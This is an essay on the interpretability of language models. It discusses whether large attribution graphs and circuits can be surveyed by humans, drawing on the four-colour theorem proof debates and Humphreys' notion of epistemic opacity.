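The finished acronym diagram is easy to follow. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a path to a box that promotes the word's first letter in the right position. These boxes lead to one labelled "say DAG", which leads to the output. Other boxes represent that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym already includes the N.

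The size at each stage, for graphs in general, is roughly this:

| Stage | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Features available in the largest transcoders | 10 million or 30 million | |
| Full graph for one prompt | about 100 active features per token | up to millions |
| Pruned graph | often hundreds | tens of thousands |
| Published diagram | a handful of boxes | a handful of arrows |

### Testing the boxes

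The diagram describes the transcoder's version of the computation, and the original model might work differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by intervening on one box at a time in the original model. They set every feature in the box to the negative of its normal value and observed the other boxes and the output. Suppressing the box for a word also suppressed the box for its first letter. The box for "DA" responded when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", consistent with the arrows in the diagram.

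Lindsey and colleagues ran a more demanding test on Haiku. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly answered "Austin". The graph has one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

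This result is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groupings before they measured the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, are more sceptical of supernodes. They argue that people supply the concepts that make these graphs readable and can then mistake those concepts for the model's own. The Sacramento result partly addresses this objection, because if the researchers had only imagined the supernode, intervening on it would be unlikely to change the answer in the expected way. But a supernode could pass this test with a few features missing or a few that don't belong, so the test does little to show where its boundaries should be.

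Tests on boxes are also much coarser than the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features together, check only the direction of the effects, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. The way the intervention works makes some effects nearly certain. The knock-on effects are the informative ones, where suppressing one feature changes a second, which then changes a third.

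Ameisen and colleagues tested the finer detail of attribution graphs on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature in the graph in turn, measured how later features changed, and compared the sizes of these changes with the influences the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which, though its predictions get much worse many layers downstream. A computer can run this comparison without anyone reading the edges.

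### What the boxes leave out

The pruned acronym graph with 55 nodes has a completeness score, but the diagrams do not. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether the parts in a diagram are enough to produce the behaviour, because they often leave out necessary parts they consider boring.

Leaving these features out is reasonable if the question is narrow enough. A reader who asks why the model answered 95 and not 94 doesn't need them, because the question assumes that the model would output a number. They are needed to explain why it output a number at all. Nobody has measured how much a diagram omits, so a reader can't tell which other questions it can answer.

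Under the heading "Graph Complexity", Ameisen and colleagues describe managing cognitive load as one of the fundamental challenges of interpretability. They explain that the basic reason for wanting features that make sense individually is to avoid having to think about all of them at once. Much of their method serves the same purpose, but they admit that the graphs are still complex and take considerable time and effort to understand. They find it hard to distil a graph into a succinct story, and they describe their published accounts as simplified versions of an already limited understanding.

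The diagram shows only part of the graph, which itself captures only part of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge these limits in their work on Haiku, calling their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They conclude that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

### How often it works, and how long it takes

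Lindsey and colleagues, who built the method, roughly estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. (Pafla and colleagues give the figure as about 35%, but the original paper says a quarter.) The case studies that Lindsey and colleagues published all come from the successful quarter.

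Some of the other three quarters may have failed for reasons other than size. Error nodes can block the path, or the interesting step can happen in the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain. Even a reader with unlimited capacity would do no better in these cases. The estimate doesn't separate them from cases where the graph contained the explanation but nobody could understand it, so it only weakly supports the argument from size.

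When the method works, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, according to Lindsey and colleagues. The overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, though testing it can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for a general audience, says that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. It adds that modern models produce chains of reasoning thousands of words long.

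One or two hours is too short to read the whole graph. At one edge per second, looking through a graph with 20,000 edges would take more than five and a half hours, so whatever these researchers understand after an hour, they understand without having checked every edge.

Researchers rely on software to explore the graph. Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive display in which a researcher can click on a node to see its connections, follow a path, return to nodes she has already visited, and look up what a feature means. Lindsey and colleagues consider this interface essential and say that the raw graphs are not particularly useful without it. Researchers therefore look up parts of the pruned graph as they need them, and they make a small diagram from it that they can understand as a whole.

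### Graphs of other models

Other groups have since built attribution graphs for models that anyone can download. Anthropic released its tools in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the software library. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations then compared their results in a joint report on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs. In that report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that the replications produced generally sensible graphs with some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces. In Gemma-2, they again found both the path through Texas and the shortcut to Austin.

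By the time of the joint report, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the website. Reading them all, at one or two hours each, would take one person about three and a half to seven years of full-time work.

The sizes look similar outside language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) measures 86 graphs from an image generator, pruned with the same 80% and 98% thresholds. The median graph had 310 nodes for target features in the part of the model that handles the image, and 493 for those in the part that handles the text. Both kinds typically kept tens of thousands of edges. The text graphs were larger after pruning even though they had started smaller, so the size of the full graph is a poor predictor of how much will be left to read.

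Better transcoders can explain more with the same number of features, though this leaves the reader with about as much to read. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best design had an average completeness score of 0.902 over 100 prompts, compared with 0.894 for another design that also had 360 active features. The gap was wider on the replacement score, a stricter measure that counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features, where the best design scored 0.617 and the other 0.577.

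Coverage may even conflict with starting from a small graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best way to get a sparse graph is to train a transcoder with five to ten times more active features than one finally wants and then prune the excess, which worked better than training for the target size directly.

### One prompt at a time

Each graph discussed so far covers a single output on a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

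Collecting graphs and looking for the parts they share may not reveal the general picture, because a model may not use the same features each time it produces the same word. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts.

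A researcher could still draw a box labelled "say 'during'" in all twelve diagrams, but the box would contain different features from one diagram to the next. The diagrams would look more alike than the graphs they summarize. Larger transcoders make this worse, because their features tend to be more specific. Smaller ones have more general features but capture less of what the model does.

The Neuronpedia report describes a similar case from Goodfire, an interpretability company that studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. One feature was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11. A graph for a war that began in 1780 would presumably contain other features in its place.

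An explanation that covers a whole task can involve thousands of features. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues counted 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit arithmetic problems. They could make sense of most of the connections between them because the features fall into recognisable families. Some respond to one of the two numbers, some act like entries in a lookup table for pairs such as 6 and 9, and some represent properties of the sum. Outside narrow domains like this one, the researchers found the connections that hold across prompts mostly hard to understand.

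## What did philosophers mean by an unsurveyable proof, and does the idea carry over to circuits?

Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a proof that nobody could read in full. The theorem is that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. The proof started a long argument among philosophers about whether it was really a proof and what people know when they accept it. They argued mostly about knowledge rather than understanding, but some of their distinctions are useful for circuits.

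### How the 1976 proof works

Appel and Haken, in their own account of the proof, credit most of its basic ideas to Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a flawed proof in 1879. The argument assumes that the theorem is false and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose some map needs five colours. Among all such maps, take one with the fewest countries. This is a minimal counterexample, and four colours are enough for any smaller map.
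2. Find a list of configurations, which are small arrangements of countries, such that every map contains at least one of them. Such a list is an unavoidable set.
3. Show that no configuration on the list can occur in a minimal counterexample. A configuration with this property is reducible.
4. The minimal counterexample must contain something on the list, and it can't contain anything on the list. So it doesn't exist.

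Kempe's list had four configurations: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. He proved correctly that every map contains at least one of these. (It is enough to consider maps in which no more than three countries meet at a point.)

A country with three neighbours is easy to reduce. If we remove it and colour the smaller map with four colours, its neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one for the removed country.

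Four neighbours are a problem only if they all have different colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in that order. Kempe started at the red neighbour and followed the chain of red and blue countries connected to it. If the chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the missing country. If the chain does reach the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of green and yellow countries from the green neighbour then can't reach the yellow one, so swapping the two colours along that chain frees green.

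When a country had five neighbours, Kempe made two swaps at once. Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890 that the two swaps can interfere with each other. Nobody managed to repair this case, so later mathematicians instead used larger configurations that contain a country with five neighbours.

The larger configurations still have to form an unavoidable set. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, uses a small example to explain discharging, the method that produces such sets. Consider a map in which every country has at least five neighbours, and give each country with $k$ neighbours a charge of $6 - k$. It follows from Euler's formula for maps that the charges add up to

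$$\sum (6 - k) = 12.$$

Now move one fifth of a unit from each country with five neighbours to each of its neighbours that has seven or more. The total is still 12, so at least one country must end up with a positive charge. We can work out which countries could:

- A country with six neighbours starts at 0 and receives nothing.
- A country with seven starts at −1. To become positive it would need contributions from at least six of its neighbours, and two of those six would border each other.
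- A country with eight or more starts too low to become positive.
- A country with five starts at 1, and keeps some of its charge only if at least one neighbour has five or six neighbours itself.

So the map must contain either two adjacent countries with five neighbours each, or a country with five neighbours next to one with six. Paul Wernicke proved this in 1904. Appel and Haken needed 487 rules for moving charge to find an unavoidable set in which every configuration was reducible.

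To show that a configuration is reducible, one checks the colourings of the ring of countries around it. In 1913 George Birkhoff studied a diamond of four countries, each with five neighbours, inside a ring of six. Wilson counts 31 essentially different ways to colour the ring. Sixteen of them extend to the diamond immediately, and Kempe's swaps convert the other 15 into colourings that do. The number of colourings roughly triples with each country added to the ring, reaching 2,461 for a ring of ten and 199,291 for a ring of 14. Appel and Haken left these checks to a computer, which took about 1,200 hours.

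Even the part of Appel and Haken's proof that didn't use a computer was hard to read. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas quotes their description of it: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche. To his knowledge, nobody had independently verified all of it. The most thorough attempt, a master's thesis, covered about 40% of the first part.

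Sources disagree about the number of configurations, partly because Appel and Haken kept shortening the list. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* reports that they got it down first to 1,936 and then to 1,482. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, also give 1,482, citing the book version of 1989. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, give 1,834 for the proof published in 1977, which would make it a stage between the other two. (Thomas's figure is 1,476, and nothing explains the difference of six.)

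### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof had changed mathematics. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. Proofs have three main features. They convince people, people can survey them, and people can formalize them, which means writing them out in a formal logical language.
2. The proof of the four-colour theorem is convincing and formalizable, but nobody can survey it, because nobody could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
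3. Our confidence in the computer rests on empirical facts, such as how reliable the machine is.
4. So running the program was an experiment, and the four-colour theorem is the first theorem that anyone knows a posteriori, meaning partly from experience and not by reasoning alone.

Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians would have to revise their concept of proof to allow for the kind of error that occurs in experiments.

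Much of this depends on what it means to survey a proof. Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko used the word very loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it step by step. Tymoczko said that no computer had ever printed out the whole proof of reducibility, which seems to imply that mathematicians needed a printout. But he also admitted that a printout would not help them much.

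Secco and Pereira clarify the idea of surveyability with a distinction Bassler introduced in 2006. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem. On their reading, parts of the four-colour proof are not locally surveyable, but the proof is globally surveyable because a reader can grasp the rules that generate and test the configurations.

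This seems right but incomplete. The four steps of the argument are short, and anyone who follows them can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem. But that reader still has no idea why such a set exists. As far as they can tell, the computer checked well over a thousand configurations and every one happened to pass. A person can therefore survey a proof globally, in Bassler's sense, without understanding why the theorem is true. Appel and Haken did not know whether any proof exists that is "elegant, concise and completely comprehensible by a human mathematical mind".

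### Is the computer's work an experiment?

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. Teller thought that a good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if a reader can't follow it, and that the same is true of a proof by a computer that uses our methods. A possible mistake gives us a reason to doubt that the proof is correct, but it doesn't make it a new kind of proof.

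Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the computer's work has an empirical element but denied that this was new. Someone who does a long calculation by hand also relies on the empirical belief that she made no slips. If they are right, much of traditional mathematics already had the empirical element that Tymoczko thought was new.

Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that we know the theorem only a posteriori, but he didn't think this made it less certain. A computer's report that it has found a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

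Tyler Burge, whose view Duede and Davey defend, denied that the knowledge has to be empirical. He compared the computer to memory. Suppose a mathematician gets halfway through a proof and remembers proving a lemma that morning. She doesn't test how reliable her memory is, and her proof contains no premise about her memory. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, and is entitled to do so unless she has reason for doubt. Burge thought that Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning faster than they could.

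Burge's defence requires Appel and Haken to understand what the program does, so that at any point they could in principle say which configuration it is testing and how. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent. Burge contrasts this with trusting a genius whose reasoning nobody else can follow. If the genius has been right many times, we have good inductive grounds for believing the next claim, but not the kind of entitlement that Appel and Haken have.

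Stuart Shanker went further than Tymoczko and denied that Appel and Haken had proved anything. He took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that we can grasp the law behind it. He thought Appel and Haken had only described an experiment. Secco and Pereira answer that a description of the program can serve as the law, because it is a rule that anyone could follow by hand, given enough lifetimes. Following Shelley Stillwell, they also distinguish calculations from experiments. An experiment may give a different result when repeated, but if a calculation does, there has been a mistake.

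*Surveyability and Mathematical Certainty* (2017) also weakens Shanker's position. It reads Wittgenstein as holding that a pattern can be called a proof only if people can agree, just by looking, whether it has the right structure. It concludes that this condition doesn't describe how we use the word "proof". Shanker needs the condition to describe actual use, since mathematicians do call Appel and Haken's work a proof.

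All these replies are about whether people know the theorem and how they know it. Someone could accept any of them without knowing why four colours are enough.

### Better checking

Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas set out to verify Appel and Haken's proof, soon gave up, and wrote their own, published in 1997, with 633 configurations and 32 rules for moving charge. They used a formal language to write out the computer's argument that the set of configurations is unavoidable, so that a person could read and check any line. But the argument has about 13,000 lines, and Thomas writes that checking them all would take "persistence and determination my coauthors and I do not possess". He saw little hope of checking reducibility by hand.

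Instead, readers could run the programs or write their own, and several students confirmed the results independently. Thomas concedes that errors in the compiler or hardware are conceivable, but he thinks a person checking the same number of cases is far more likely to slip than a computer is to make the same error on every run and every system. This is a practical answer to Tymoczko, because the part of the proof that depends on machines may be empirical but is also the part least likely to go wrong.

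Gonthier was less satisfied in *Formal Proof*, because running a program many times doesn't reveal a programmer's mistake, the most common cause of "computer" error. In 2005 he and his collaborators completed a formal proof of the whole theorem, based on the same 633 configurations, in Coq, a system that checks every logical step. Testing a single configuration with a ring of 14 can involve about 20 million cases, but it takes only a couple of short commands in Coq because Gonthier had already proved the testing program correct.

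A sceptic no longer has to read the proof, but she must still read the definitions to make sure that the theorem Coq has checked is really the four-colour theorem. These are about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines on the real numbers. Local surveyability is now almost irrelevant to whether the proof is correct.

Gonthier also claims that formalizing a proof helps people understand why it works, since they have to make every step explicit and look for every simplification. The project provides some evidence for this, since it produced a new way to define when a map can lie flat on a plane, and one part of the formal proof turned out simpler than the informal version behind it. But these insights came from writing the formal proof, so someone who only runs it doesn't gain them.

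### More configurations and more insight

The proof that Inoue and colleagues posted in March 2026 needs 8,202 configurations, about 13 times as many as the 1997 proof. They wanted a faster way to colour maps, and keeping the list of configurations short did not help with that.

The earlier proofs guarantee only one reducible configuration, or one short loop of countries that can equally be used to shrink the map. To colour a map with $n$ countries, an algorithm finds this configuration or loop, removes it, and starts again on the slightly smaller map. Each of the roughly $n$ rounds takes about $n$ steps, for a total of about $n^2$. Inoue and colleagues proved that every map contains many such configurations or loops, in proportion to $n$, far enough apart not to touch. Each round can therefore remove a fixed fraction of the map, which reduces the total to about $n \log n$. In an October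 follow-up, *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time*, the same six researchers reduced it to about $n$, which is the best possible.

| Proof | Configurations | Steps to colour $n$ countries |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1976 | 1,936, later 1,482 | about $n^4$ |
| Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas, 1997 | 633 | about $n^2$ |
| Gonthier, 2005 | the same 633 | no new method |
| Inoue and colleagues, 2026 | 8,202 | about $n \log n$, then about $n$ |

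In the larger proof, Inoue and colleagues also found that reducible configurations occur in large "flat" regions, where the charge is exactly zero. Earlier proofs had found them only where countries have relatively few neighbours. Similar flat regions exist on other surfaces, such as a doughnut, so the method may help with colouring problems there as well.

Inoue and colleagues point out that "no human needs to look at our configurations". Their program sorts more than $2^{100}$ possible neighbourhoods into groups and checks them within a couple of hours on a powerful machine. They say that they use a computer when the code for a case analysis is easier to understand than the analysis done by hand. They intend people to read and understand everything except the program's run.

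Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, told Quanta Magazine that he would like a proof that doesn't use a computer, and he is still looking for a simpler explanation of why four colours suffice. So a proof can get longer and teach mathematicians more without answering that question, which is the one most people would ask.

### Proofs from an opaque source

People wrote the programs behind all of these proofs, but some recent proofs come from AI models, which are themselves hard to understand. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them. OpenAI cautions that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

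Duede and Davey had already argued that a formal proof can give us a priori knowledge even if its source is opaque and nobody can survey the proof. In their view, a neural network is like Burge's genius, so its output alone gives us only inductive grounds for believing a claim. But if the network writes out a formal proof, a simple checking program can go through the steps exactly as a person would. We then rely on the checker, which is transparent, so the proof's source no longer matters.

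Machine checking settles whether the theorem is true, but not what else we get from the proof. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that being formalizable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. If they are right, a collection of machine-checked proofs could be entirely correct and still teach us little.

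### A circuit explains something already known

Before 1976, nobody knew whether some enormous map might need a fifth colour. If one configuration on Appel and Haken's list had turned out not to be reducible, the theorem would have been unproved until they replaced it. A circuit, by contrast, explains an output that researchers have already observed. GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" whether or not Wang and colleagues found the right 26 heads, so a mistake in the circuit would cast doubt only on their explanation of that preference.

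Tymoczko's main worry was that a theorem might rest on an experiment. That worry doesn't apply to circuits, because everything we know about trained networks already rests on experiments.

The same difference makes global surveyability more important for circuits than for proofs. A proof that nobody finds enlightening still does its main job, showing that the theorem is true. A circuit explanation isn't needed to establish what the model would say, because everyone already knew that. If nobody can grasp the explanation, it may still be useful to consult, but it has failed to explain why the model behaves as it does.

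### Exact and approximate steps

A configuration is either reducible or not, so if all 8,202 configurations pass an exact test, the conclusion is as secure as it would be with 633. But the steps of a circuit explanation are only approximately right, so adding steps can add error. Each step can also be roughly right while the explanation as a whole is badly incomplete. For example, the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit largely do what their labels suggest, but the circuit reproduces few of the model's mistakes.

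A computer can test a circuit without anyone reading it, but the result is a score that depends on the details of the test. Nothing in this field can settle a question conclusively, as Gonthier's checker can, except proofs about the accuracy of very small networks.

### Who wrote the rules

Burge's defence of Appel and Haken depends on people having written the rules their program followed, but nobody wrote the rules that GPT-2 small follows. In the philosopher Kathleen Creel's terms, which Duede and Davey use, the 1976 program is algorithmically transparent and a trained network generally isn't.

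People wrote the methods for finding circuits, such as path patching and the pruning of attribution graphs. A researcher who trusts a pruned graph without reading all its edges is therefore partly in Appel and Haken's position. She can be confident that this procedure, applied to this model and prompt, gives this graph. But she needs further evidence, mostly from interventions, that the graph shows how the model works.

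The missing rules also affect whether anyone can survey a circuit globally. Secco and Pereira could say that readers grasp the whole four-colour proof because its cases come from rules that are short enough to read. A circuit comes without such a rule, so researchers have to look for one afterwards. Sometimes they succeed, as in two-digit arithmetic, where someone who knows the families of features needs to look at only a few members of each. If a circuit has no such pattern, or nobody finds it, the shortest description anyone has is the full list of the circuit's parts.

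A long list of cases is also easier to manage than a network of interacting parts. Each configuration is tested independently, so nobody has to think about two of them together. The heads in a circuit affect one another, so a reader can't tell what a backup head contributes without knowing what the name movers are doing. In this respect 26 heads may be harder to grasp than 1,482 configurations, and counting components understates how hard a circuit is to understand.

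### The indirect object identification circuit

A person can check the 26 heads one at a time, and Wang and colleagues tested what each class of heads does. But nobody could survey their completeness test, which has so many cases that they tried only a random sample. This gap is worse than the one that troubled Tymoczko, because Appel and Haken's computer checked every case their proof required, while the circuit cases outside the random sample included serious failures.

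The circuit's three-step summary is easy to understand, but a reader can learn little from it about the parts it leaves out. She could understand all three steps and still not know what the negative heads do. The short version of the four-colour proof, by contrast, specifies what the computer has to show about each configuration, so a reader knows what the cases she hasn't read contribute to the argument.

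### Attribution graphs

A computer calculates every edge in a pruned attribution graph, so our inability to survey the graph locally matters less than it seems, even though its tens of thousands of edges make it look like the clearest case of this problem. Rereading the edges by hand would be of little use, as would recolouring all the rings in the four-colour proof.

The labels are a bigger worry, because people write them, and they proved unreliable even in arithmetic, where Ameisen and colleagues could check every case. Appel and Haken's proof had a similar weakness, because the hundreds of pages meant for human readers went largely unchecked, although other people could rerun the computer's part.

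Global surveyability is the harder problem. Researchers deal with it by grouping features into supernodes, just as mathematicians take in long proofs in pieces. *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (Lamberov, 2024) adds a third type, mesoscopic, between local and global, where a person grasps a group of elementary steps together.

In a proof, such a group might be a lemma. A mathematician can use a lemma without remembering its proof, because the rest of the argument depends only on the lemma's statement. With a supernode, the rest of the model may depend on more than the label. The supernode labelled "say DAG" stands for several features that researchers grouped by judgement, and another part of the model may respond to a difference between those features that the label doesn't mention.

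## Is a large circuit essentially opaque in Humphreys' sense?

Like the four-colour proof, most computer simulations take far more steps than anyone could check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys based the general concept of epistemic opacity on this, and other philosophers have since applied it to neural networks. Williams and colleagues describe interpretability as a set of approaches to the opacity of networks. If a large circuit explanation is itself opaque in Humphreys' strongest sense, researchers have only explained a network that nobody can fully know with an explanation that nobody can fully know either.

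Humphreys and most of his critics wrote about simulations, not circuits, but the two literatures have started to overlap. *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks, 2025) addresses the same problem as Humphreys and cites both the indirect object identification circuit and Lindsey and colleagues' study of Haiku.

### Humphreys' definitions

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines two kinds of opacity. Both are properties of a process, such as a program's run from input to output:

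- A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a certain time if there is some epistemically relevant element of it that she does not know at that time.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of those elements.

In a 2004 book quoted in Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Humphreys had described transparency, the opposite of opacity. A process is transparent to someone who can break it into modular steps that are methodologically acceptable, both individually and together.

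The weaker kind of opacity is very common, because one unknown element is enough to produce it. The way Gao and colleagues' model closes quotation marks was opaque until somebody found the attention head that copies the mark. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, notes that weaker opacity can disappear as a person learns more, whereas essential opacity depends only on the person's capacities. The argument from size is about limits on what people can grasp, so it requires essential opacity.

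### What the definitions leave open

The definitions are relative to a person, but people often call a process opaque without saying to whom. Beisbart (2021) suggests in *Opacity thought through* that they mean opaque to someone with average human or scientific abilities. Humphreys goes further and claims that, for most simulations, no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand the computations.

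It is also unclear what a person has to know about each element. Beisbart lists several options: that the element exists, what function it has, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, treat the process as an argument for its output. On their reading, a person must have access to every step and be able to survey the steps, which means checking them in a finite time. (They go on to argue that people can trust an opaque process if it is reliable.)

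"Impossible" also needs interpreting. If it meant logically impossible, almost nothing would be essentially opaque, because there is no contradiction in the idea of a person reading a billion steps. Durán and Formanek therefore take it in a common-sense way, as impossible given people's finite time, space and mental abilities. This fits Humphreys' view that philosophers may not credit people with unlimited memory "in principle", just as they may not say that people can in principle see atoms.

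### The network's run

Suppose GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. We could divide its run into 156 elements (144 attention heads and 12 layers of neurons) or into individual multiplications. The model has about 124 million weights and uses nearly all of them for every token, so it performs about 124 million multiplications per token.

Beisbart thinks a choice like this creates a dilemma for Humphreys. If the elements are large, they are clearly relevant, but there are few enough for a person to know. If they are small, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Either way, the process doesn't meet the definition of opacity.

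The dilemma seems less serious for networks than for simulations. Scientists wrote the large steps of a climate model, so they know what each step is for. But nobody designed the attention heads of GPT-2 small to do particular jobs, so researchers have to work out what a head does by studying its details, such as which words it attends to and which tokens it promotes. Someone who can list all 156 large elements knows little more than that they exist. If knowing an element includes knowing its function, then the small elements matter, and the run is a good candidate for essential opacity.

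### The explanation of the run

Humphreys' definitions of opacity apply only to processes, so they don't apply to a circuit explanation, which is a description. San Pedro similarly argues that algorithms and equations are not opaque in themselves, although a process that uses them may be.

We can get around this in two ways. Researchers can run a circuit by itself with everything else frozen, and this smaller run is a process. Or we can follow Durán and Formanek and treat the explanation as an argument that leads from the prompt to the output. In both cases the elements are the circuit's nodes and edges.

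The table below is illustrative. It assumes that a reader spends ten seconds on each element, about enough time to read two labels and a number.

| What she reads | Elements | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the indirect object identification circuit | 26 | about 4 minutes |
| The same circuit's edges, as Conmy and colleagues drew them | 1,041 | about 3 hours |
| Edges in a pruned attribution graph | 20,000 | about 56 hours |
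| Edges in a full attribution graph | 1,000,000 | about 2,800 hours |
| Multiplications in GPT-2 small, for one token | 124,000,000 | about 344,000 hours |

Fifty-six hours is seven working days, and 2,800 hours is well over a year of full-time work. Only the last row's total, about 170 years of full-time work, is longer than a human life. So a person can come to know every edge of even a full attribution graph one at a time, though she can't attend to all of them at once.

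The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers. Let $K_t(e)$ mean that she knows element $e$ at time $t$, and let $\Diamond$ mean that her nature allows it. Then these are two different claims:

$$\forall e\; \Diamond\, \exists t\; K_t(e) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Diamond\, \exists t\; \forall e\; K_t(e).$$

The claim that someone can know every element of a circuit could mean that she can know each one at some time or other, or that she can know them all at a single time. Humphreys mentions a time in his definition of ordinary opacity but not in his definition of essential opacity. San Pedro takes essential opacity to mean that she can't know the full details at any given time, which denies the second claim.

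### Having in mind, recalling and looking up

Whether she can know 20,000 edges at one time depends on what it takes to know something at a time.

If knowing all the relevant elements of a process means holding them in mind at once, the pruned graph is essentially opaque. But so are the 26 heads, and so is any calculation that fills a few pages. Humphreys can't have meant this, because he says this inaccessibility was new to theoretical science in the 1940s, when electronic computers first automated the steps between a theory and its application. By then, people had been doing calculations too long to hold in mind for centuries.

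Knowing could instead mean being able to recall. An adult knows tens of thousands of words while thinking about hardly any of them, so human memory can hold 20,000 items. The edges of a graph would be much harder to learn, since most of them are arbitrary numbers linking features with similar labels. A person almost certainly couldn't memorize a million of them.

There is a good reason to require surveying as well as access, as Durán and Formanek do. On the most generous reading of Humphreys' definition, a researcher knows whatever she can look up. With the right software she can find any edge in a few seconds, so no graph that fits on a computer would be opaque to her. But a computer can also store all 124 million multiplications, and it would be strange to conclude that everyone who has the file knows how GPT-2 small works.

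The middle reading is the most plausible. It implies that the 26-head circuit is not essentially opaque, that a million-edge graph probably is, and that a pruned graph is a borderline case that depends on the reader's memory. (Whether understanding requires more than recall is a separate question, which Humphreys' definitions don't settle.)

A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) defines "Humphreys opacity" as the inability to survey the steps in time for whoever has to make a decision. Fifty-six hours might be fine for a scientist writing a paper but too long for an engineer who must decide tomorrow whether to release a model. A hundred engineers could divide the 20,000 edges and finish in about 33 minutes, but each engineer would then know only 200 edges.

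### Which elements count after pruning

A reader who has memorised a pruned graph knows all the relevant elements if only the surviving edges count as relevant, but not if every edge with any effect on the output counts, because pruning removed most of those edges.

The problem with the second option is that researchers choose how much to prune. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs had anywhere from 27 to 236 nodes depending on that choice. If surviving pruning were enough to make a node relevant, anyone could make an opaque process transparent by pruning more, so something other than the pruning threshold has to determine what is relevant.

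To decide which elements of a process are epistemically relevant, Beisbart asks the same question of every process, which is why its outcome arose. He objects that if relevance depended on what each reader wanted to know, opacity would be arbitrary, since a process would be transparent to anyone who didn't care about its elements.

This works for a single outcome, but a circuit explanation may have to cover many. The 26 heads include much of what is relevant to GPT-2 small usually picking the right name, but not the parts Zhang and colleagues had to add to explain its mistakes. Someone who knows the 26 heads perfectly could know most of the relevant elements for one outcome and miss dozens for another.

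The number of relevant steps also depends on what the reader already knows. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as relevant while another finds it too trivial to mention. Durán and Formanek give the example of a programmer who understands the small hardware circuit that adds two digits and can therefore treat each addition as one step. Similarly, a researcher who knows how induction heads work doesn't have to think through their queries and keys again. Training can therefore make an explanation less opaque to someone without improving her memory.

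### Knowing every step without understanding

Beisbart objects mainly that Humphreys' definitions are about knowledge and leave out understanding. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next. She may still not see that the first fact is part of the reason for the second, and she may be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong.

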